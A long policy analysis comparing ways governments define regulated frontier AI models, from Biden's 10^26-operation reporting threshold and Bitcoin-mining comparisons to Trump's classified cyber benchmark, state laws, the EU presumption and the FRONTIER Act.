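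Martin Casado, a partner at the same firm, made the point about policy in general. In an essay in Fortune (2024), he lists "attempting to regulate math" and adding backdoors to phones among the approaches that have failed every time. In the same passage, he credits export restrictions on computer chips with "limited but likely positive outcomes". These views are hard to reconcile, because a chip ban limits how much arithmetic a foreign company can do, while Biden's threshold let a company do as much as it liked.

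### The literal claim, premise by premise

The claim about the text needs three premises:

1. The order counts any operation on whole or floating-point numbers, whatever it is for.
2. Some computations that have nothing to do with AI take more than 10^26 such operations.
3. Anyone whose computation takes more than 10^26 operations has to report it.

The White House text defines integer and floating-point operations without mentioning their purpose, so an integer addition in a payroll program counts as an operation just as one in training GPT-4 does.

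Supercomputers are the obvious place to look for examples of the second. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), from the organization that ranks them, lists El Capitan at 1.809 × 10^18 operations per second on the Linpack benchmark. At that speed,

10^26 ÷ (1.809 × 10^18) ≈ 5.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or one and three-quarter years. El Capitan is no longer the fastest machine. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced in June that a Chinese system had overtaken it, at 2.198 × 10^18, and LineShine still led in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It would need a little under a year and a half.

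Few real jobs run like Linpack, though. ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings* gives El Capitan's results on two other benchmarks. One allows less precise numbers, as AI training does. The other, HPCG, resembles calculations in scientific research, which spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

| Machine and benchmark | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 |
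|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, mixed precision | 1.67 × 10^19 | 69 days |
| LineShine, Linpack | 2.198 × 10^18 | 1.4 years |
| El Capitan, Linpack | 1.809 × 10^18 | 1.75 years |
| LineShine, HPCG | 2.2 × 10^16 | 144 years |
| El Capitan, HPCG | 1.741 × 10^16 | 182 years |

A simulation that used all of El Capitan for a year at HPCG speed would perform about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, or half a percent of the threshold. Counting assignments, as the order's definition literally requires, might raise that total by 50%. The second premise would be weak if physics were the only example.

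### Ten to the twenty-sixth in 22 seconds

Bitcoin mining is a far better example. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to the currency's public record. To win, a miner must combine the block with a number and run the result twice through a scrambling function called SHA-256, trying different numbers until the output falls below a set target. Mining machines guess because no shortcut is known, and the whole network makes about 10^21 guesses per second.

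Each guess takes two runs of the function's main routine. (A third run deals with data that stays the same from guess to guess, so the machine can do it once and reuse the answer.) A run consists of 64 rounds of about 26 operations, the preparation of 48 extra pieces of data at 13 operations each, and 8 final additions:

64 × 26 + 48 × 13 + 8 = 2,296

Two runs therefore take about 4,600 operations. At 10^21 guesses per second, the network does 4.6 × 10^24 operations per second and reaches 10^26 in about 22 seconds.

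This is open to some dispute, because only about 1,200 of the 4,600 operations are additions. The others shift or combine individual bits, and a lawyer could deny that these are "mathematical" operations. Counting only additions, the network needs 83 seconds. The network was also less than half as fast in October 2023, so it would have needed roughly one to three minutes then. None of this is grounds for denying the second premise.

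The network has no single owner, but regulators can hold individual operators responsible, and they would also pass the threshold. A company with 5% of the network would reach 10^26 operations in about seven minutes. A single mining machine of a common 2024 type makes about 200 trillion guesses per second, or 9 × 10^17 operations per second, and would reach 10^26 in about three and a half years. If Biden had required reports on computation of any kind, the requirement would therefore have covered people running one machine at home.

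### "Model" and "trained"

Biden's order did not cover cryptocurrency mining, because the duty applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and mining does not train a model. The order does not define "trained", but it defines machine learning as techniques for training algorithms "to improve performance at a task based on data". Mining software does not improve at guessing. Each guess is independent of the one before, so the trillionth is no more likely to succeed than the first, and the machine keeps no parameters.

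Mining also falls outside the rule on computing clusters. About 110 mining machines in one building exceed 10^20 operations per second, but they do not need fast links to one another, and their chips can compute only one function, so their capacity "for training AI" is zero. Volunteer projects that run on people's home computers, such as Folding@home, fall outside the rule because the machines are not in a single data center.

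The two words therefore exclude Bitcoin without any help from the 10^26 threshold. Computations that fit parameters to data are usually covered by the two words, so only the threshold excludes them.

Take an ordinary statistical fit. Fitting a formula with p variables to n records takes roughly 2 × n × p² operations. A lender with 300 million borrowers and 1,000 facts about each would need

2 × (3 × 10^8) × (10^3)² = 6 × 10^14

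operations, which one H100 could do in about a second. Even with a million variables, the lender would need 50 trillion records to reach 10^26, or some 6,000 for every person alive. The fit may well count as a trained model, but it is nowhere near the threshold.

GraphCast, a well-known learned weather model from 2023, also falls far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Google DeepMind trained it for about four weeks on 32 of Google's own AI chips. Even at peak speed throughout, the chips would have performed about 2 × 10^22 operations, nearly 5,000 times too few. Climate scientists arguably also train a physics-based simulation when they run it with different settings and keep those that best match past observations. They too would run out of supercomputer time long before reaching 10^26 operations.

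Recommendation systems are a harder case, because large companies update them continually as users click on things. Suppose a company spends 10^23 operations a day on updates, which about 2,900 H100s could do at 40% utilization. After 1,000 days the total is 10^26. Biden's text has no time limit and no rule on when an updated model becomes a new one, so the company would then have "a model that was trained" with enough operations, even though it only recommends videos and each month's training used about 3 × 10^24 operations.

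The order did not make clear whether the threshold covered every model or only potential dual-use foundation models, so it is unclear whether the company had to report. On the narrower reading, its recommendation system is exempt. On the broader reading, the text literally covers the system, and critics can fairly cite it as an example of ordinary commercial computing that the order reaches, although it is an odd basis for a campaign about mathematics.

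### Wording that would meet the objection

BIS's proposal to count operations per training run would have exempted the recommendation system, and it used the defined term "AI model". But it might have let developers stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into several runs.

A clearer version might read:

> A company must report an AI model if training it, by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to fit data, took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in total. Operations for any other purpose do not count. A model that can only rank or recommend existing items is exempt.

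The first two sentences exclude mining and simulation without requiring anyone to interpret the word "trained". The third excludes the recommendation system, and the words "can only" keep a chatbot that also recommends films within the rule. But the second sentence would probably also exclude the operations a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission counts. A government that wanted to include those operations would have to name them.

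No wording of this kind would have satisfied Andreessen or Horowitz, whose complaint was never really about drafting.

### Will reports grow into limits?

Mowshowitz, who supported the order, summarized it as requiring developers to report the training run and its safety precautions, after which you "can do what you want", but still thought it reasonable to worry that such rules become stricter over time. The AI researcher Andrew Ng predicted that they would, because computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold applies to smaller and smaller companies, and because governments tend to make reporting requirements more burdensome.

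The falling cost of computing is a real but gradual problem for a fixed threshold. At the rate of decline that Heim and Koessler cite, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost $1 million around 2037 and $1,000 around 2058. The threshold could therefore cover start-ups within fifteen years. It would take decades to reach hobbyists, and competent officials would have revised it by then.

Later government actions are better evidence. The European Union set a lower threshold than Biden's and attached duties to assess and reduce risks. The Treasury's investment ban and BIS's export license requirement, which reused Biden's operation count, were also stricter than his reporting requirement.

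Some researchers want limits that go much further than Biden's order. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations and require clusters larger than about 16 H100s to be in monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, which comes closer to banning an area of mathematics than anything in Biden's order. No government has adopted it.

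The American reporting threshold, however, never fell. BIS proposed to keep it at 10^26, and California's legislators used the same figure in 2025. The federal reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the revocation as the start of a year spent "systematically dismantling" Biden's work on AI safety. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, while rules in a statute can be hard to change, as the old limits on supercomputer exports were.

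Axios reported that by May 2026 the White House was seeking an agreement with the leading AI companies over their newest models. On 12 June, nearly a year and a half after the reporting duty had ended, it imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, following suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. Anthropic then took both offline, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). The restrictions were far more burdensome than a quarterly report, and officials applied them to named products without using an operation count.

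The critics were right that a government worried about AI would go beyond asking for information. But there is much less support for the idea that counting operations led to restrictions, since an administration that had dropped the count adopted restrictions anyway. A published threshold at least lets companies anticipate when a rule will apply to them.

(Andreessen also said that the order would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of large companies. Hetzner's article describes the order as regulating who could operate the fastest supercomputers, which may be how Andreessen understood it. In fact anyone could operate one. The owner of a large enough cluster had to report it, and the companies with such clusters were mostly the would-be cartel.)

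### Should mathematics be off limits?

Horowitz argues that AI is math, so restricting AI models means either "outlawing parts of math" or telling people they "can't do enough math", and that a free country should do neither.

Everything a computer does is arithmetic, including pricing insurance, setting the odds in a slot machine and processing a forged bank transfer. State regulators in the US can reject many insurers' rates and test slot machines before casinos install them, and nobody considers this a ban on probability theory. The law governs what people do with calculations in these and many other fields.

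This reply works against Horowitz's slogan but only partly defends Biden's threshold, because the duty to report began before anyone had used the model. Ng and many others wanted to regulate applications, such as medical devices or self-driving cars, but not the underlying technology. A defender of the threshold has to add that rules on use may come too late for some models. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, officials can't recall those weights. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence about compute and risk, regardless of whether the danger comes from "math".

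The comparison with nuclear secrecy is weaker than either the investors or the official seem to have thought. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI. Under the general classification rules, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, which does not cover the linear algebra in undergraduate textbooks. But the fear has a precedent from 1978, when the government used a patent law to impose secrecy on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew the order after an outcry.

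### The encryption precedent

Sinofsky compares Biden's order to the encryption export controls of the 1990s, which he wrongly recalls as a temporary ban on encryption. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but they needed a license to export strong encryption software, which the rules classed as a munition. Officials treated posting code on the internet as exporting it, and activists mocked this by printing a short encryption program on T-shirts. Sinofsky expected rules on open-source AI to lead to the same absurdity.

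Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method that he called Snuffle, as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him that he needed a license. He sued in 1995, and in May 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court ruled for him in *Bernstein v. United States*. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

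1. Cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so it is speech that the First Amendment protects.
2. A rule that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint, which courts allow only with strict safeguards.
3. The export rules had no such safeguards. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, there was no firm deadline for appeals, and applicants could not take a refusal to court.

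The decision is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The judges wrote that they were not treating all software as expression. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the opinion, and the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Later that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, a different appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but said the government had more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

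These cases would matter a great deal if the government required a license to publish a training method. They might also matter if it required a license to publish a model's weights, although people can't read billions of parameters as an explanation. BIS avoided most of that dispute by exempting published weights from its export rule.

The Bernstein rulings offer very little basis for challenging Biden's threshold. Bernstein won the right to publish an idea, which the order did not restrict. A mathematician could have posted complete instructions for training the world's largest model online without notifying the Commerce Department. The duty to report began only when someone carried out those instructions, or planned to, using tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing. A company could have objected that the reports forced it to speak, which is a separate First Amendment question,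 but the government routinely requires businesses to hand over information.

### The right to compute

Some legislators have tried to protect running computations as well as publishing ideas. Montana was the first state to do so, with its Right to Compute Act of April 2025. Under the Act, government actions that "restrict the ability to privately own or make use of computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to the strictest test that American courts apply to laws that burden basic rights. The Act's definition of computational resources covers hardware, software and networks.

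Montana's Act lists some compelling interests that can justify restricting computation, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and abating nuisances from data centers. It also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has since published a version for other states. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have introduced their own proposals.

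A law like Montana's could not have blocked the reporting requirement in Biden's order, because a state cannot limit what the federal government requires under a valid federal law. Even if Congress enacted the same text for federal agencies, a company that had to file a report would find it hard to show that the requirement restricted its use of its computers. It would have a much better case against a ban on training above 10^24 operations. The government would then have to prove that the ban was necessary and no broader than it had to be. To do so, it would need far better evidence of what a model trained at that scale can do than anyone published in support of the 10^26 reporting threshold.

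## Definitions that do not count operations

A government can also define the AI it is concerned about by what a model can do, how it ranks against the best models, how much electricity a data center needs, or how much money a developer makes or spends. Presidents, legislators and researchers have tried or proposed all of these since January 2025. The table compares them with Biden's operation count.

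| Test | Can a developer know in advance? | Can an outsider check? | Does it age? | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation count (Executive Order 14110) | Yes, from its training plan | Roughly | Yes, as training methods improve | Includes large harmless models; misses small dangerous ones |
| Classified hacking test (Executive Order 14409) | Only by asking officials | No | Yes, unless officials keep updating it | Misses dangers other than hacking |
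| Close to the state of the art (Executive Order 14141) | Only if it knows its rivals' results | Rarely | No | Drops models that are still dangerous |
| Over 100 megawatts of new demand (Executive Order 14318) | Yes | Mostly | Slowly | Includes data centers that never train a large model |
| Company spending on AI research | Yes | From audited accounts | Yes, with inflation | Includes big spenders on harmless AI; misses small laboratories |
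| Operation count plus revenue (California, New York) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Misses efficient models, even from rich companies |
| Presumption at 10^25 operations (EU) | Mostly | Roughly | Yes, but officials can correct for it | Depends on officials' judgment |

### The NSA's classified benchmark

Trump's Executive Order 14409 directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A model that does well enough is a "covered frontier model". According to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, determines the threshold after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. The director presumably also applies the threshold to each model, although the sentence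 describing the director's role refers only to where the threshold lies.

The order gives no operation count or other figure for a model's size. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) suggested state laws as reference points, and anyone who attributes a threshold of 10^26 to the order is probably thinking of those laws. The order doesn't mention energy use either, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes covered models as the "most powerful, high-energy models available".

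Developers can choose whether to take part. Those that do can ask officials whether a model they are building qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. Latham & Watkins notes that the 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else in April, the government could get access as early as 30 January.

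A capability test has a big advantage over an operation count because it applies however the developer achieved the capability. A hacking test would cover even the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, if they hacked well enough. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls a government benchmark of this kind a "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models than Biden's order.

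But this benchmark covers only one kind of danger. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping amateurs make biological weapons would not qualify, even though that risk was one of Biden's main worries. More models would also meet a fixed pass mark every year, as once-rare abilities become common.

### What the unpublished framework reportedly contains

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to finish both the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been finished by the deadline, according to The Next Web, and staff went through it with leading AI companies the next day. The White House did not publish it.

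Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it, and limit its own employees' access.

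If this is accurate, the order's definition is based on how well a model hacks, while the framework's reported definition is based on national security more generally, as well as the model's rank and whether its weights are private. A model as good at hacking as Mythos, the Anthropic model whose abilities alarmed officials in April 2026, might pass the NSA's test for years, but it would stop being state-of-the-art as soon as several better models came out.

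The framework also gives developers little notice. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so a company might learn only at the end of development whether its model qualified. By contrast, Biden's officials could ask about a training run before it started.

The reported definition leaves out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This exclusion is the hardest part of the definition to justify on security grounds, because published weights can't be recalled, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China, because it relies on cooperation. That explains why the framework can't do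 much about Chinese developers, but not why it excludes American developers of open models.

The exclusion may not help American open-weight developers much. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others could benefit from fewer obstacles while they try to catch up.

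### The argument over secrecy

The order doesn't explain why the benchmark is classified. One plausible reason is that a good test of hacking might include unfixed software flaws or techniques that the NSA uses. Another is that developers who knew the questions could train a model to fail them.

These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the pass mark, but they don't apply to the framework as a whole, which isn't classified. The official who spoke to The Next Web gave no security reason for withholding it. The official's only comment on unclassified material was "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A published version could have shown whether open models are covered and which officials run the review without revealing any test questions.

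Critics from different political camps objected. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask for its criteria.

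Secrecy also favors the largest companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while companies that weren't invited to the meeting had to rely on press reports. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text published. A large developer can telephone the official in charge, but a start-up might not know its model is close to the threshold and would have no way to find out.

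The Congressional Research Service raised the concern that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers can't really decline. After the government imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models on 12 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

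Both episodes came before the agencies finished the framework, so they are not evidence of how it works. They do show why a company might treat an invitation to take part as an instruction. The order itself doesn't forbid anyone from releasing a model, so the pressure comes from other powers, such as export controls, which the definition of a covered frontier model doesn't limit.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the unanswered questions. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent.) The main change since August is a separate agreement. According to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed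 a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the end of September, with independent audits and internal controls. The agreement defines who is covered by listing the companies that signed. Anyone can check the list, but it leaves out new companies until they are invited to join.

### Definitions relative to the state of the art

Executive Order 14141, which Biden signed on 14 January 2025, had already used a definition based on how models rank against each other. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal land that companies could lease for "frontier AI data centers". To qualify, a data center had to be able to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art in either performance or the computing used.

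Such a definition never needs updating, because it moves whenever the best model does. It is also very vague. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations. To match that in 100 days at 40% utilization, a data center would need

9.4 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 seconds × 0.4 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 275,000 H100s.

If 300 days is a reasonable time, about 92,000 H100s are enough. If matching the best models' performance is enough, the number could be far lower, since Anthropic has advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. About 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. The same wording therefore allows answers that differ almost tenfold.

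The vague definition did limited harm in an order about leasing land, because companies applied voluntarily and officials could choose among them. It would be a serious problem in a rule with penalties, since a developer would have to know how much computing its competitors had used, or how well their unreleased models performed.

A relative definition also ties danger to a model's rank. A model that can break into a hospital's computers today will probably still be able to next year, when it is no longer among the best and the definition no longer covers it. That lapse is acceptable in a rule meant only to give early warning, but a rule meant to keep dangerous models secure needs a fixed level of ability.

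### Electrical power

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14141 in July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, which offers large data centers faster federal permits. The new order replaced the earlier order's relative test with a fixed threshold. A facility counts as a data center project if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data generation.

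The electricity test is the easiest in the table to apply. A builder has to agree on a supply with the electric utility long before the first chip arrives, and the utility, the permitting agency and often the neighbors know the figure. The test also avoids questions about numerical precision, discarded training runs and synthetic data.

A power capacity of 100 megawatts translates only roughly into computing. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 of them. At 40% utilization, they would take about 41 days to do 10^26 operations. The amount of computing that 100 megawatts can support rises as chips improve, but slowly. A newer B200 needs about 2 kilowatts on the same basis, so 100 megawatts can run only 50,000 of them, with a combined 8-bit speed about 60% higher than that of the H100s.

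Power draw is a poor indicator of what a data center is used for. A 150-megawatt data center that only runs chatbots meets the 100-megawatt threshold, but the supercomputer El Capitan, which draws about 30 megawatts, does not. A company could also train a very large model across several sites that each need less than 100 megawatts.

These errors matter less because the order grants a benefit. A company that qualifies by mistake gets its permits sooner, and a company just under the threshold has a reason to exaggerate its plans. If the same threshold triggered reports or inspections, companies would have a reason to stay below it by building at 99 megawatts.

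### Rules aimed at companies

In a June 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers instead of models. A company's duties would depend on characteristics such as its annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an example threshold. They argued that many of the risks come from how a company operates, including how well it protects its models and how it uses them internally before release.

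A threshold based on annual AI research spending avoids most of the problems with counting operations. A company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research is over the threshold whether it uses the money for pre-training, reinforcement learning, distillation or a new training method. The company knows its own budget, and auditors can check it.

Accountants would have to decide what counts as AI research. An online retailer might employ thousands of engineers to improve its product recommendations, and a carmaker might spend billions on self-driving software. Both could exceed $1 billion without building anything like a chatbot, let alone a dangerous one. The test also misses a small laboratory that makes a very capable model cheaply, for example by distilling somebody else's. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is therefore best suited to risks that only rich companies can create.

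A test based on revenue instead of spending has a different gap, because it misses a company that raises billions from investors and trains a leading model but sells nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

### State laws that combine a count with revenue

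Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer". Every frontier developer has to publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

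New York's RAISE Act now defines large developers by revenue, as California's law does. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 instead used spending on compute, with a threshold of $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced the spending test. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a bill, SB 315, in 2026. Latham & Watkins note that all three measures define a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

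The revenue test addresses one of the main complaints about a fixed count by sparing small companies most of the work. But it cannot bring in companies whose models fall below the operation threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose best models each took 8 × 10^25 operations has no duties under California's law, however capable the models are. This gap looked theoretical in 2023, but Anthropic's efficient models have since made it a practical concern.

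To keep the law up to date, California's legislators required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend changes but can't make them itself.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act relies less on an operation count. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the test is relative to the state of the art, as in Executive Order 14141. Because that test is hard to apply, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets it.

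A company can rebut the presumption. In practice it works like this:

1. The company notifies the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will.
2. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks, and has to support the argument with evidence.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the strict duties apply.

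The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, on grounds such as benchmark results or the number of business users. Unlike a fixed count alone, this combination can correct for both models wrongly included and models wrongly left out. A company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to add fifty languages to an unremarkable chatbot could ask for an exemption, and the Commission could designate a small model that turned out to be unusually capable.

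The presumption gives developers less certainty than an ordinary threshold would. A developer above 10^25 operations knows that it has to notify the Commission but not whether its argument against the presumption will succeed, and a developer below 10^25 can't be sure that the Commission will leave it alone. The Commission also needs enough technical staff to judge the arguments. If it rejects nearly all of them, the presumption becomes an ordinary threshold.

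These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine companies that break them. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation, but the threshold was still 10^25 in June 2026, according to Latham & Watkins.

### Bills in Congress

The most detailed federal bill goes back to counting. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and sorts developers into three tiers:

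- **Frontier developers** have trained such a model or started to. They must publish a report on each new one and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
- **Very large frontier developers** have passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. They must also hire a licensed outside organization to keep assessing their precautions.

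An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, added a revenue threshold for frontier developers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The new bill only partly closes the loophole this created. Its lowest tier has no revenue test, which *Congress moves at tech pace* praises as closing the loophole, but its large tier requires revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spent $6 billion and sold nothing would therefore never have to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

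Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test allows the duties to cover laboratories with no sales, and the lower operation count allows them to cover rich companies with efficient models. Anthropic added that a capability threshold might make sense later, as the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls.

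In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, criticized a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. He wrote that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That would be true of a threshold of 10^25 operations alone, because a training run of that size cost only about $7 million in 2024, which many start-ups can afford. Sacks would be wrong, however, if the bill includes the company test from Anthropic's June proposal, since few start-ups earn $500 million or spend $1 billion a year.

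The FRONTIER Act would also attach much heavier consequences to 10^26 than Biden did. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with a right to go to court. Neither the suspension power nor these protections would cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. If such a model seemed dangerous, officials would have to use other powers, such as the export controls they applied to Anthropic in June.

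Under the bill, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. They would have to review it at least every two years and take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, which only Congress could do. A 2025 bill with the same threshold required Congress to approve any new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

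Other legislators would define the systems they cover by use instead of operation count. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which the Congressional Research Service lists among bills that would require evaluation before release, applies to algorithms that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. A bank's credit score could therefore need an evaluation, while the largest language model might not if nobody used it for such decisions. This approach is reasonable for addressing discrimination, but it can't provide any warning about a model that nobody has used yet.

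Neither bill seemed likely to pass soon. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that, according to her sources, the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing.
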